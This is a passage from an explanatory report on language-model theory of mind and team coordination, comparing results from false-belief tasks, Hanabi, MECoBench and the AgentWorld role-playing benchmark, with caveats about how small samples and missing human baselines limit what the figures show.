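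Acting was harder than answering questions for most models. On tasks that involved a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of success were about an eighth as high when it had to act as when it had to answer questions. With a drop this large, a model that passed 90 per cent of the question versions would pass about 53 per cent of the acting ones. GPT-5 showed no clear difference between the two. It completed about 80 per cent of the acting tasks and was the only model to outperform the people, although its results varied more between settings than theirs did. For both people and models, true beliefs were easier to create than false ones.

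The gap between answering and acting reflects planning as well as theory of mind, because a model that acts has to find a sequence of moves that achieves all the goals together, whereas it can answer questions one at a time. The comparison with people is also uneven, because people could drag things around in a visual display and had first passed two simple tasks of the same type.

The characters in this experiment only watch and follow the model's directions, without considering why it moved something. In Hanabi, Ben's response depends on why he thinks Ann gave a hint, so she has to predict his interpretation as well as what he can see. GPT-5's result shows that a language model can plan for what others will believe, but not that it could coordinate with a partner who is also reasoning about its intentions.

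### Do the results apply to teams that can talk?

If Hanabi players could talk freely, private codes would lose most of their value, and a player who didn't understand a message could ask about it. Agents that score low in Hanabi therefore won't necessarily fail at a task where they can talk.

Talking helps most when one agent's work depends on another's. *MECoBench* (2026) compares pairs of agents with and without messages in simulated physical environments. In tasks they could do in parallel, messages raised the success rate of pairs using the model Gemma4-31B from 72 to 83 per cent. In tasks with steps that had to be done in order, messages raised success from 18 to 82 per cent.

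Agents that can talk still make mistakes about what their teammates know. *AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) describes a test with 100 tasks in an online role-playing game. Each team has 3 to 20 members with different skills and equipment. In one task, a lumberjack supplies logs, a woodworker makes them into sticks, and a wizard combines five sticks with a bead to make a magic staff. The agents can send each other any message, but they can't see each other's observations or past actions.

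Each agent in AgentWorld takes one action per round, and sending a message uses up that action. A hint in Hanabi also uses up a turn, but a message in AgentWorld can contain far more information. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, completed 52 per cent of the tasks and sent about 11 messages per task. GPT-5 Mini completed 36 per cent and sent 44 messages per task. The table shows Gemini 3 Flash's results under different conditions, with random play for comparison.

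| Condition | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Random actions | 5.7% |
| Team with a plan written by people, but no messages | 17.6% |
| Team with no messages | 22.9% |
| One agent with all the roles and items | 28.6% |
| Ordinary team with messages | 52.0% |
| Team whose coordinator sees every message | 60.0% |

Messages clearly helped, but the smaller differences are uncertain. Most of the percentages are consistent with a set of only 35 tasks, while the 52 per cent comes from all 100. The ordinary team completed 54.3 per cent of a 35-task subset used for other experiments. If the last condition used the same subset, the team completed only two more tasks with better communication, and the apparent harm from the written plan was also about two tasks.

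Shu and colleagues classified 61 errors in Gemini 3 Flash's messages. The most common type, at 38 per cent, was an outdated or redundant message, such as asking whether the sticks were ready after the wizard had already made the staff. They think the likely cause is a mistaken idea of what other agents were doing. Language models make a related error in Hanabi when they repeat hints because the prompt doesn't include what their teammates already know. Keeping track of teammates may therefore be difficult in both kinds of team.

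The comparison can't show much more than that, because an agent could understand its teammates perfectly well and still fail for other reasons. Even with the coordinator, the team failed 40 per cent of the tasks, and Shu and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to planning over many rounds and sharing out resources. Knowledge of the game also mattered, since removing the written guide to recipes and monsters cut success from 54.3 to 29.4 per cent in the 35-task subset.

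The 52 per cent also doesn't measure how far AI teams are behind people, since no human teams attempted the tasks. All four main models were smaller or cheaper ones, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and a 70-billion-weight version of DeepSeek-R1, so the result doesn't show what the strongest models of September 2026 could do.
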